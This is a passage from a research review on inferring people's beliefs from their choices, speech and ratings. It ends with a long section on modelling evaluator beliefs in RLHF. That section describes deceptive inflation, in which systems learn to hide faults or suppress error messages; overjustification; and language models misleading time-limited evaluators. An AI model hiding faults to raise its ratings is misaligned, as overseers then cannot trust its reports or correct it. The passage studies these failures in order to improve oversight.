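Researchers disagree about whether people who give a single number are reporting their median, the value they think most probable or a random draw from their beliefs. Someone drawing at random would pick a bin with a 20% chance twice as often as one with a 10% chance. According to the fitted model, people would pick it about 15 times as often, so they mostly gave the value they thought most probable. They also favored round numbers, with more than 40% putting the coffee at about 150°F.

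For the marbles, people's slider ratings didn't match their choices. On the sliders, people on average rated 1, 5 and 10 marbles sinking as about equally likely. But when they had to choose, nearly everyone said 5 was more likely than 1 and 10 was more likely than 5. Franke and colleagues suggest that people thought of the most likely outcome, usually that all 14 sink, and picked whichever option was closer to it. A researcher who treated the choices as comparisons of probability would therefore have inferred the wrong distribution.

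### What a listener's interpretation reveals

People also show what they believe when they interpret what someone else says. Models in the rational speech act tradition treat a listener as using Bayes' rule:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

A listener interprets a remark by combining a likelihood, which comes from a model of how speakers choose their words, with their own prior beliefs. The way someone interprets a remark is therefore evidence of what they already believed.

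Franke and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Justine Kao and others in 2014, about remarks such as "That watch cost a million dollars." People tend to hear this as an exaggeration that expresses the speaker's feelings about the price. Kao's model explained people's interpretations well, using separate measurements of what people expected watches to cost. In the model, a listener can hear a price as an exaggeration only if they already considered that price unlikely enough.

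That experiment used the prior to predict the interpretation, but we can also infer the prior from the interpretation. Suppose a listener hears someone say that a watch cost a thousand dollars. The listener thinks that a speaker would say this 90% of the time if it were true, and 1% of the time as an exaggeration if the watch had cost less. If the listener thinks the literal and exaggerated readings are equally likely, their prior probability that the watch cost a thousand dollars must have been about 1.1%. If they are 90% sure that the speaker meant it literally, their prior must have been about 9%.

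As with the dark windows, these answers depend on the assumed likelihood. If an undecided listener thinks people exaggerate 5% of the time instead of 1%, their prior must have been 5.3%. An odd remark might also change the belief that the researcher is trying to measure. Franke and colleagues' model predicted that almost everyone would think one marble sinking was more likely than none, but people didn't answer that way. They may have taken the question as a hint that the marbles were unusual, and assumed that all 14 would behave alike.

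Speakers reveal beliefs they never state. Someone who asks "When does the shop reopen?" assumes that it is closed. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) classifies expressions of belief by their form, supporting evidence, certainty and tone, all of which affect how people interpret a claim.

### Sentences about what someone else believes

A remark such as "she thinks the keys might be in the drawer" describes a belief that the speaker can't see. A series of papers by Lance Ying, Tan Zhi-Xuan and others explains how listeners judge whether such a remark is plausible. Their method translates the remark into a logical formula, uses inverse planning to infer beliefs from the actions of the person it describes, and compares the two.

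The experiments use an animated puzzle in which a player crosses a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and some of the keys are in closed boxes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) used the first version, in which the player knew what was in every box but the people watching did not. If the player needed a blue key and walked past box 1, observers could conclude that the player did not think it held one.

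In that study, 100 people rated statements about the player's beliefs across 18 scenarios. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.92. The correlation was only 0.04 for a model in which the player always moves physically closer to the gem, without fetching keys first.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, then allowed the player to be uncertain or wrong. The method has four steps:

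1. A language model translates the sentence into a formula about the probability the player gives to something. "The player thinks there might be a key in box 2" means that this probability is at least 0.20.
2. Inverse planning assigns a posterior probability to each combination of goal, initial belief and box contents.
3. The program checks which of the candidate beliefs make the formula true, and adds up their probabilities.
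4. It adjusts the total as if the sentence and its negation had been equally likely at the start.

The thresholds in step 1 give each word a numerical meaning. The probability threshold is 0.20 for "could" and "might", 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes", 0.80 for "should", and 0.95 for "must" and "certain".

A simple case shows why step 4 matters. Suppose a red key is in one of three boxes. The model represents a belief as three equal weights spread over the boxes, which gives ten candidate beliefs. Only the one with all three weights on box 1 counts as believing that the key is in box 1. Six have at least one weight on box 1, which is enough to count as believing that the key might be there. Now suppose the player walks to box 1, and the chance of this is 90% with three weights on box 1, 70% with two, 30% with one and 5% with none.

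| Sentence | True of | Ordinary posterior | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player believes the key is in box 1 | 1 belief in 10 | 26% | 76% |
| The player thinks the key might be in box 1 | 6 beliefs in 10 | 94% | 91% |

The ordinary posterior for "believes" is low mainly because few of the candidate beliefs fit the word. In the first study, people ignored such base rates and rated a sentence highly when the player's actions supported it. The model fitted their ratings better with the adjustment (0.92) than without it (0.86).

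For the new experiment, Ying and colleagues asked 42 people to write sentences about what the player believed at the start and end of 20 scenarios. This produced 469 usable sentences. Another 198 people then rated a selection of them, including some from other scenarios that the researchers chose because they were implausible. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human ratings.

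| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player always moves closer to the gem | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player knows what is in every box | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Assuming that the player knows everything worked very well in the first study but failed almost completely once the player could be mistaken. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same ratings they used to evaluate the full model, which could have inflated its correlation with them. But when they chose the worst thresholds within a plausible range, the correlation fell only to 0.71. GPT-4o did worse, even though its prompt described the player's movements and included people's ratings of other sentences about the same scenario. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores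 are weak evidence of how current models would do.

Translation was a smaller source of error. Llama 3.1 8B translated 91% of sentences correctly when its output was restricted to valid formulas, and 69% without that restriction. When it had to translate straight into comparisons of probabilities, without intermediate terms such as "believes" and "might", it got only 42% right even with the restriction.

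The model did badly on statements about what the player knew at the start, where the correlation was 0.31 even with correct translations. It treats knowledge as true belief. In one scenario the player walks confidently past two boxes towards the third, and the model gives a high probability that the player knows what is in it. People disagreed, apparently because the player had not looked inside. An observer who takes "she knows" to mean only that she has a confident and correct belief will miss what the phrase implies about her evidence.

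Like the triangle in the lunch experiment, the cartoon player has no beliefs of its own, but the thresholds could still help listeners infer what real speakers believe. If the walker says that the shop "might" be open, the listener can infer that the walker thinks the probability is at least 20%. The walker probably puts it below 75%, because a more confident walker would have said "I think it's open." However, people in the experiment seemed to shift the thresholds to suit the situation, so these figures are only a rough guide.

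### Later work on belief sentences

People mention only a few of the beliefs they attribute to someone. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) studied how people choose which ones to mention. In the study, 41 people saw a player's actions and ranked three plausible statements by how natural each was as a description of the player's beliefs. Their rankings correlated at 0.81 with those of a model that ranked statements by whether the belief caused the action, compared with 0.36 for a model that used only how likely the statements were to be true.

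If the player walks to box 1, people would rather say "she thinks there's a blue key in box 1" than "she thinks box 2 is empty", even if she has just seen that box 2 is empty. So if a witness doesn't mention a belief, that is weak evidence that the person lacked it. The researchers fitted the weights in each model to the same rankings, and many scenarios did not clearly separate statements about causes from statements that were only true and informative.

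Other work automates building the model. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the instructions and pictures for a task and write a program describing the setting and what the person might want or believe. A separate program then did the Bayesian inference. On the food-truck problem, this system's correlation with human judgements was 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. OpenAI's o3, answering directly, reached 0.52 and 0.45. When Gemini drew the conclusions itself from the program it had written, the correlation for beliefs fell to 0.03.

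The system's advantage over o3 was smaller on mazes with keys and doors. It was clearly better only when one key could open several doors, and the two did about equally well on the other four versions. The system also needed instructions that spelled out every possible action, and it read each picture square by square.

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to several people with different information. *Who Knows What* keeps a separate record of what each person could see or hear, so evidence available to one person doesn't automatically count towards another's beliefs. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* describes a programming language for beliefs about beliefs. In one example, Zoe meets Ali at a bar and infers that he probably works nearby. The next day, she uses that inference to guess which bar he will choose. To predict where Zoe will go, an observer has to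 model her inference about Ali.

### Asking language models for expert priors

Statisticians have long asked experts for priors to use when data are scarce, but the experts need training in probability and their time is expensive. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) asked language models for priors instead.

Their method builds a prior for a linear model, which multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers describe the task and ask the language model to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each weight. They repeat this with 100 rewordings of the request and combine the answers into one distribution. They then use Bayes' rule to update this prior as real data arrive.

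Capstick and colleagues tested the method on one artificial dataset and five medical ones. The most convincing test used private records of urinary tract infections in people with dementia, which the language models could not have seen in training. Predictions that used a language model's prior reached a given accuracy more than six months earlier in the study than predictions that used an uninformative prior. The benefit varied with the task and the model. For heart disease, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned a standard bell curve centred on zero, which did no better than the uninformative prior. GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did considerably better.

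The researchers also compared the prior GPT-3.5-turbo gave when prompted for it with the prior implied by its predictions. To find the implied prior, they gave the model invented cases without outcomes, told it to predict as a linear model would, and calculated which weights would produce its answers.

The two priors differed on all five medical tasks. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference ranged from 0.15 for an underactive thyroid to 0.39 for urinary infections. The weights implied by the predictions were often close to zero, as if the model had little information about which features mattered. Capstick and colleagues suggest that either the stated prior misrepresents what the model has learned, or the model fails to use what it has learned when it predicts. They think the second is more likely, which fits with how useful the stated priors were.

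They also checked how the predictions changed when the model saw real cases. The change was close to what Bayes' rule requires for diabetes, but not for heart disease. Capstick and colleagues think it feasible that future models will follow Bayes' rule reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo is now old, so the size of the gap may be different in newer models. The comparison is still worth making for any model whose stated expectations someone plans to rely on.

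Capstick and colleagues describe a different approach by Gouk and Gao, in which a language model generates and labels example cases, which then serve as the prior. A model that has memorised a public dataset could reproduce it this way, making the model's knowledge seem greater than it is. AutoElicit gave more accurate predictions than this method.

### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

A single action rarely contradicts what someone says, because an observer can usually explain a mismatch by assuming that the person values the reward differently. If the walker says there is a 30% chance that the shop is open but still sets out on a walk with a disutility of 4, the walker might value the groceries at 14 instead of 10.

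The existing evidence is mixed. When undergraduates estimated how long a typical pharaoh reigned, their answer explained the predictions other students had made about particular pharaohs. In Franke and colleagues' study, the same people answered all three kinds of question, and one model could account for most of their answers. Neither study involved actions with real consequences. The tennis players' serves had consequences, and the serves were closer to the best targets than the spots the players said they aimed for.

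An observer can therefore treat a statement as one more piece of noisy evidence, and add a term for it to the model used for actions:

P(belief, reward | actions, statement) ∝ P(actions | belief, reward) × P(statement | belief) × P(belief, reward)

This assumes that what the person says depends only on what they believe. In the lunch example, after seeing the walk, the observer was 38% sure that the student had given his favourite truck a 50% chance of being there. Suppose the student now says "about 50%", and the observer thinks he would say this 60% of the time if it were his real belief and 20% of the time if he believed one of the alternatives. The observer becomes 65% sure. The probability that the favourite truck is worth 20 to the student rather than 10 also rises from 68% to 75%, because a less confident student must have been keener to make the walk.

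## Using models of human beliefs to interpret feedback on AI systems

People's ratings of an AI system's work reveal something about what they want, but the ratings depend on what people think the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who took this approval at face value would conclude that people like to see a hand in front of a ball. Knowing that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball, the developer could instead infer that they like grasping, and reward that.

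### From inverse reinforcement learning to human feedback

In the early to mid 2010s, many AI safety researchers expected inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to be one of the main ways to teach machines human values. The simplest plan was to take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, use IRL to infer a reward function from it, and train a system to maximise that reward. The most impressive systems of the time, such as AlphaGo, could not predict what people want, so the values had to come from somewhere else. People recognised early that the plan was naive, partly because human behaviour isn't fully rational.

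In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed cooperative IRL, in which a person and a robot work together towards a reward that only the person knows. The person can choose actions that teach the robot what they want. But cooperative IRL still assumes that people know what they want. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, a researcher's retrospective, describes a version in which a person finds out what they like by trying things. The main result was that a robot that ignores this learning can prevent the person from ever finding out. The researcher still thinks the point is right, but says it is hard to turn into an algorithm because the robot would have to track a probability distribution over the person's own probability distribution.

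By 2022, a simpler method had become the default. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the system to score well on the reward model. Like IRL, this infers a reward from what people choose. It usually assumes the softmax choice rule, which for two options is

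P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

If evaluators see everything that happened and choose this way, the value of every output can be inferred from enough comparisons, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. But evaluators often see only part of what happened. For example, a software agent may work in the background for hours, and the user may read only its summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the true values in the formula with the values the evaluator expects, given what they saw.

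### A rating as an equation

Lang and colleagues represented the evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré think this is unrealistic for complex tasks, and suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as "finished the task" or "contains a security hole". For each feature of an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, their model has three numbers:

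- f, how strongly the feature is really present;
- g, how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, given what they saw;
- w, the reward the evaluator attaches to it.

The episode's true value and its rating are then

value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

rating = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

The same rewards appear in both equations, so a developer can learn them from the ratings and use them to calculate true values. A human belief model consists of the features, the values of f and g, and anything the developer already knows about the rewards. At first, Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows this model exactly and only has to infer the rewards. The evaluator's beliefs can be wrong in any way, unlike the known beliefs in Choi and Kim's method.

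For example, suppose an AI system writes software. Finishing the task is worth w₁ to the evaluator and a hidden fault is worth w₂. In one episode, the evaluator sees a finished task, thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a fault, and gives it 4.6. In another, the evaluator finds a fault and gives it 1. The developer has two equations:

w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 4.6

w₁ + w₂ = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.9w₂ = −3.6, so w₂ = −4 and w₁ = 5. This works even if the first episode did contain a fault. In that case, its true value was 1 and the evaluator overrated it by 3.6, but the developer only needs to know how likely the evaluator thought a fault was.

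Ordinary RLHF treats each rating as a judgement of what really happened. Suppose the evaluator misses nine faults out of ten and rates those episodes 4.6, the same as episodes without a fault. The average rating for faulty work is then 4.24. A reward model trained on full records of the episodes would subtract 0.36 for a fault instead of 4.

Random errors in ratings are less damaging than errors caused by false beliefs. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), between a sixth and a third of preference labels must be randomly swapped to halve the reward signal. But a false belief about well-hidden faults pushes every rating in the same direction, and collecting more ratings won't correct the error.

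### What ordinary training rewards

The evaluator in this example would give a faulty episode a rating of 1 if the system reported the fault and 4.6 if the system hid it. Training on these ratings therefore encourages the system to hide faults. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In their own example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and if the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the agent learns to suppress them during training.

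Training can also reward systems for justifying their work more than is useful. Suppose a system does sound work and could add a long log that removes all doubt about it. The time spent reading the log would lower the work's real value from 5 to 4.8, but removing the evaluator's doubt would raise the rating from 4.6 to 4.8. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's.

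They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and ordinary RLHF favours behaviour that is not the best, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons. Lang and Forré also cite experiments by Wen and others in which language models trained with ordinary RLHF misled human evaluators who had limited time or expertise. The evaluators came to think the models were better at answering questions and programming than they were.

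### What the ratings leave open

The two ratings in the software example were enough because the evaluator's suspicion differed between them. If the evaluator thought a fault was 10% likely in every episode, the developer would have only the first equation, and many pairs of rewards would fit it:

| w₁ | w₂ | Predicted rating | Value of sound work | Value of faulty work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | 4.6 | 5 | 1 |
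| 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 4.2 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

A system trained on the last pair would add faults on purpose. If no rated episode made the evaluator think of a fault, w₂ would drop out of the equations and could be any number.

Lang and Forré call what remains the "ambiguity". It consists of every change to the values of episodes that the developer could make by changing the rewards without affecting any rating. Unlike reward shaping, these changes can alter which behaviour is best even if the world stays the same.

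They call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. A model is sure to be complete if the true features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the rated episodes. In the software example, sound work has a 1 for "finished" and a 0 for "fault". Ten-ninths of the first belief (1 and 0.1) minus one-ninth of the second (1 and 1) gives these values. Applying the same weights to the ratings gives 10/9 × 4.6 − 1/9 × 1 = 5, the correct value.

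Evaluators can therefore misjudge particular episodes, but they must suspect each kind of problem that matters at least some of the time. Lang and Forré illustrate this with an evaluator who rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The ratings are consistent with the evaluator liking security holes. A fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator notices a hole, removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole.

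Knowing something about the rewards in advance can make up for missing ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a developer can infer how much a child likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons from her ratings of four stories. Three stories are enough if the developer already knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

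Lang and colleagues tested the general idea on two small installation tasks with a simulated evaluator. In four settings, ordinary RLHF taught the agent the wrong behaviour. When they gave the learning program the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because the feedback was ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in theory in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. The experiment shows that modelling beliefs can help when the model is exactly right, but a developer working with real people won't have an exact model.

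### A model that contains the true one

A developer may not know which features an evaluator thinks in terms of. Lang and Forré propose using a richer model that covers the evaluator's. This means that, whatever rewards the evaluator might have, some rewards in the richer model give every episode the same value and every observation the same rating as the evaluator's model does. If the richer model is also complete, any rewards in it that reproduce the ratings also give the right values, so the developer doesn't need to find out the evaluator's features.

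Suppose the evaluator thinks only about "faults", while the developer's model distinguishes crashes from data leaks. The developer's model can match the evaluator's by giving crashes and leaks a reward of −4 each. But it has three unknown rewards, so two ratings are not enough to determine them. If the fault the evaluator found was a crash, a third rating of 1 for an episode with an obvious leak would determine the reward for leaks. In general, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers, so a richer model may need more varied ratings.

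Restrictions on the rewards can offset this. Lang and Forré describe a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares, which gives 16 arrangements. The evaluator sees the grid only from below and can't tell some arrangements from their mirror images. If the model allows any reward for pressing in each arrangement, the ratings can't rule out rewards that favour one arrangement and penalise its mirror image. The ambiguity disappears if the developer assumes that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

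### Building the model from a foundation model

Nobody could write out such a model by hand for a realistic task. Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and treating its internal activations as the features:

1. Run a capable foundation model on the full record of each episode. Its activations stand in for the true features, f.
2. Make a second version of the model that processes only what the evaluator saw, and whose activations stand in for the evaluator's beliefs, g.
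3. Find weights on the second version's activations that predict the evaluator's ratings.
4. Apply the same weights to the first version's activations, and use the result as the reward for training.

The proposal relies on evidence that foundation models represent many human concepts linearly, so that a weighted sum of activations can show how strongly a concept is present. If the evaluator's features are all sums of this kind, and the second version gets the evaluator's beliefs right, the model covers the evaluator's model. The developer doesn't need to know which sums the evaluator's features are.

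Making the second version is the most speculative part. If the evaluator only lacks some information, and the foundation model couldn't infer it from the same view, the developer can show the same model only what the evaluator saw. This is close to ordinary RLHF, except that during training the reward model no longer receives information the evaluator never saw. If the evaluator saw the evidence but didn't understand it, the second version has to miss what the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to consider the input as a typical evaluator would, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable checkpoint.

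A prompt might change only what the model writes. Lang and Forré cite work in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. But they also cite a model trained to predict human behaviour in experiments, whose activations also predicted people's brain activity during the same task.

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researcher has chosen, so that the researcher can calculate the ambiguity and predict the result.

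*BASIS* (2026) tests whether language models can work out what people believe, in four areas including software engineering and education. Scores for inferring hidden beliefs ranged from about 36 to 69. In a smaller test, giving a model a predicted belief and user profile improved its solutions most on cultural tasks, by 11 to 12 points, so even an imperfect guess about someone's beliefs can be useful. But *BASIS* scores the beliefs that models state, while Lang and Forré's approach requires the activations to match. Differences like those between GPT-4's priors and people's would also change g.

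The first version also needs access to everything the evaluator cares about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a simulated feeding task in which the success rate was 97% when the reward model could observe all the relevant features and 4% when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

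### What evaluators think the system can do

An evaluator who can't see whether a piece of software has a fault must rely on a prior about the system that wrote it. If the work is worth 5 points and a fault subtracts 4, an evaluator who trusts the system and thinks a fault is 5% likely will give the work 4.8, while one who distrusts it and thinks a fault is 40% likely will give the same work 3.4. If the distrustful evaluator also gave 1 to obviously faulty work, a developer who assumed that this evaluator's prior was 10% would infer a penalty of about 2.7 for a fault instead of 4.

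Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether beliefs about an agent's abilities change people's preferences. They recruited 259 people to judge videos of driving. They led one group to expect a safe driver and another to expect an unsafe one, and set no expectation for a third. They analysed data from 46 people in each group.

The preferences of the "safe" and "unsafe" groups differed significantly (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we ignore ties, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other about two times in three. The group without an induced expectation did not differ significantly from either of the others. The experiment is good evidence that such beliefs can affect feedback, but because it compares two deliberately opposed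 expectations, it doesn't show how much labellers' everyday beliefs about AI systems distort their ratings.

Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators' prior beliefs exactly matched how a system behaves, and they reasoned perfectly, training on their ratings would have the same goal as training on the true values, even if they saw none of the system's behaviour. Evaluators can't have such accurate beliefs about a system that is still in training, because its behaviour keeps changing.

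### When the belief model is wrong

A wrong belief model can do more harm than ignoring beliefs, but Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator in the software example thought a fault was 30% likely in the first episode, and so gave it 3.8. A developer who assumed 10% would infer rewards of about 4.1 and −3.1 instead of 5 and −4, and the trained system would still avoid faults.

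The less the evaluator's beliefs vary, the smaller the errors in the developer's estimates of them must be. Suppose the evaluator never finds a fault, and the developer has ratings for only two episodes, in which it estimates that the evaluator thought a fault was 10% and 12% likely. If the second figure was really 9%, the ratings will be 4.6 and 4.64. Because the rating rises with the estimated probability of a fault, the developer will infer that a fault is worth +2. The system would then try to create hidden faults, which is worse than treating them as harmless, as ordinary RLHF would have done.

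When ambiguity remains, some of the rewards that fit the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does, as an example from Lang and colleagues shows. They suggest developing learning methods that are cautious when the feedback leaves rewards uncertain. In the two-episode example, a developer could try a range of plausible beliefs, find that even the sign of w₂ depends on which beliefs are assumed, and ask for more ratings before training. Lang and Forré leave to future work the theory of models that only approximately cover the true one.

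### When evaluators differ

Evaluators also have different beliefs from one another, but for numerical ratings the developer needs only their average belief. For example, if half the evaluators see no chance of a fault and half think there is a 20% chance, they will give ratings of 5 and 4.2. The average is 4.6, the same rating that one evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance would give. The average belief is not enough if the people who suspect the most faults also mind them the most. It is also not enough for choices between two outputs, because the softmax rule is nonlinear, so averaging choices is not the same as averaging beliefs.

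The same person may also rate differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during labelling could distort preference data and proposes a way to audit for this. Such changes are harder to model than stable differences between people, because knowing who gave a rating isn't enough to correct it.

### Using the model to please or mislead

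A model of what people believe could help a system tell them what they want to hear. In Lang and Forré's method, the second version of the foundation model predicts how an evaluator will rate what they see. A developer who trained a system to maximise the predicted rating would teach it to hide faults where evaluators are least likely to look.

The method uses the prediction only to infer rewards. It trains the system on the value calculated from the full record, so an episode with a hidden fault gets 1 even if the evaluator would have rated it 4.6. Avoiding explicit belief models wouldn't remove the danger, because ordinary RLHF already rewards systems for looking good without them. A developer could also use the gap between the predicted rating and the calculated value, here 3.6, to decide which episodes people should inspect more closely. But this protection fails if the first version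 of the model misses the fault too.

### Correcting the belief before the rating

Developers can also try to give evaluators more accurate beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest combining ratings based on partial views with a smaller number based on the full record, which take more work, or letting evaluators question the system about what it did. Questioning helps only if the system's answers are truthful, and getting a system to reveal the information it has is an unsolved problem.

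*RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulation of the consequences of an AI consultant's advice before they rate the advice. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings led to better outcomes for users than training on immediate feedback, and users remained satisfied. However, the evaluator's belief then depends on the simulation, and the paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

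Another option is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to produce the reward labels for training. It also describes 2025 work on four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system. Success rates for all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

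*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) uses the cooperative IRL setting, but gives each side information the other lacks. The person knows the rewards, and the AI knows how its actions lead to what they both observe. In each round, the AI can go ahead with a proposed action or ask the person first, and asking and overseeing each carry a penalty. When the AI goes ahead without asking, it learns nothing from the person's response in that round.
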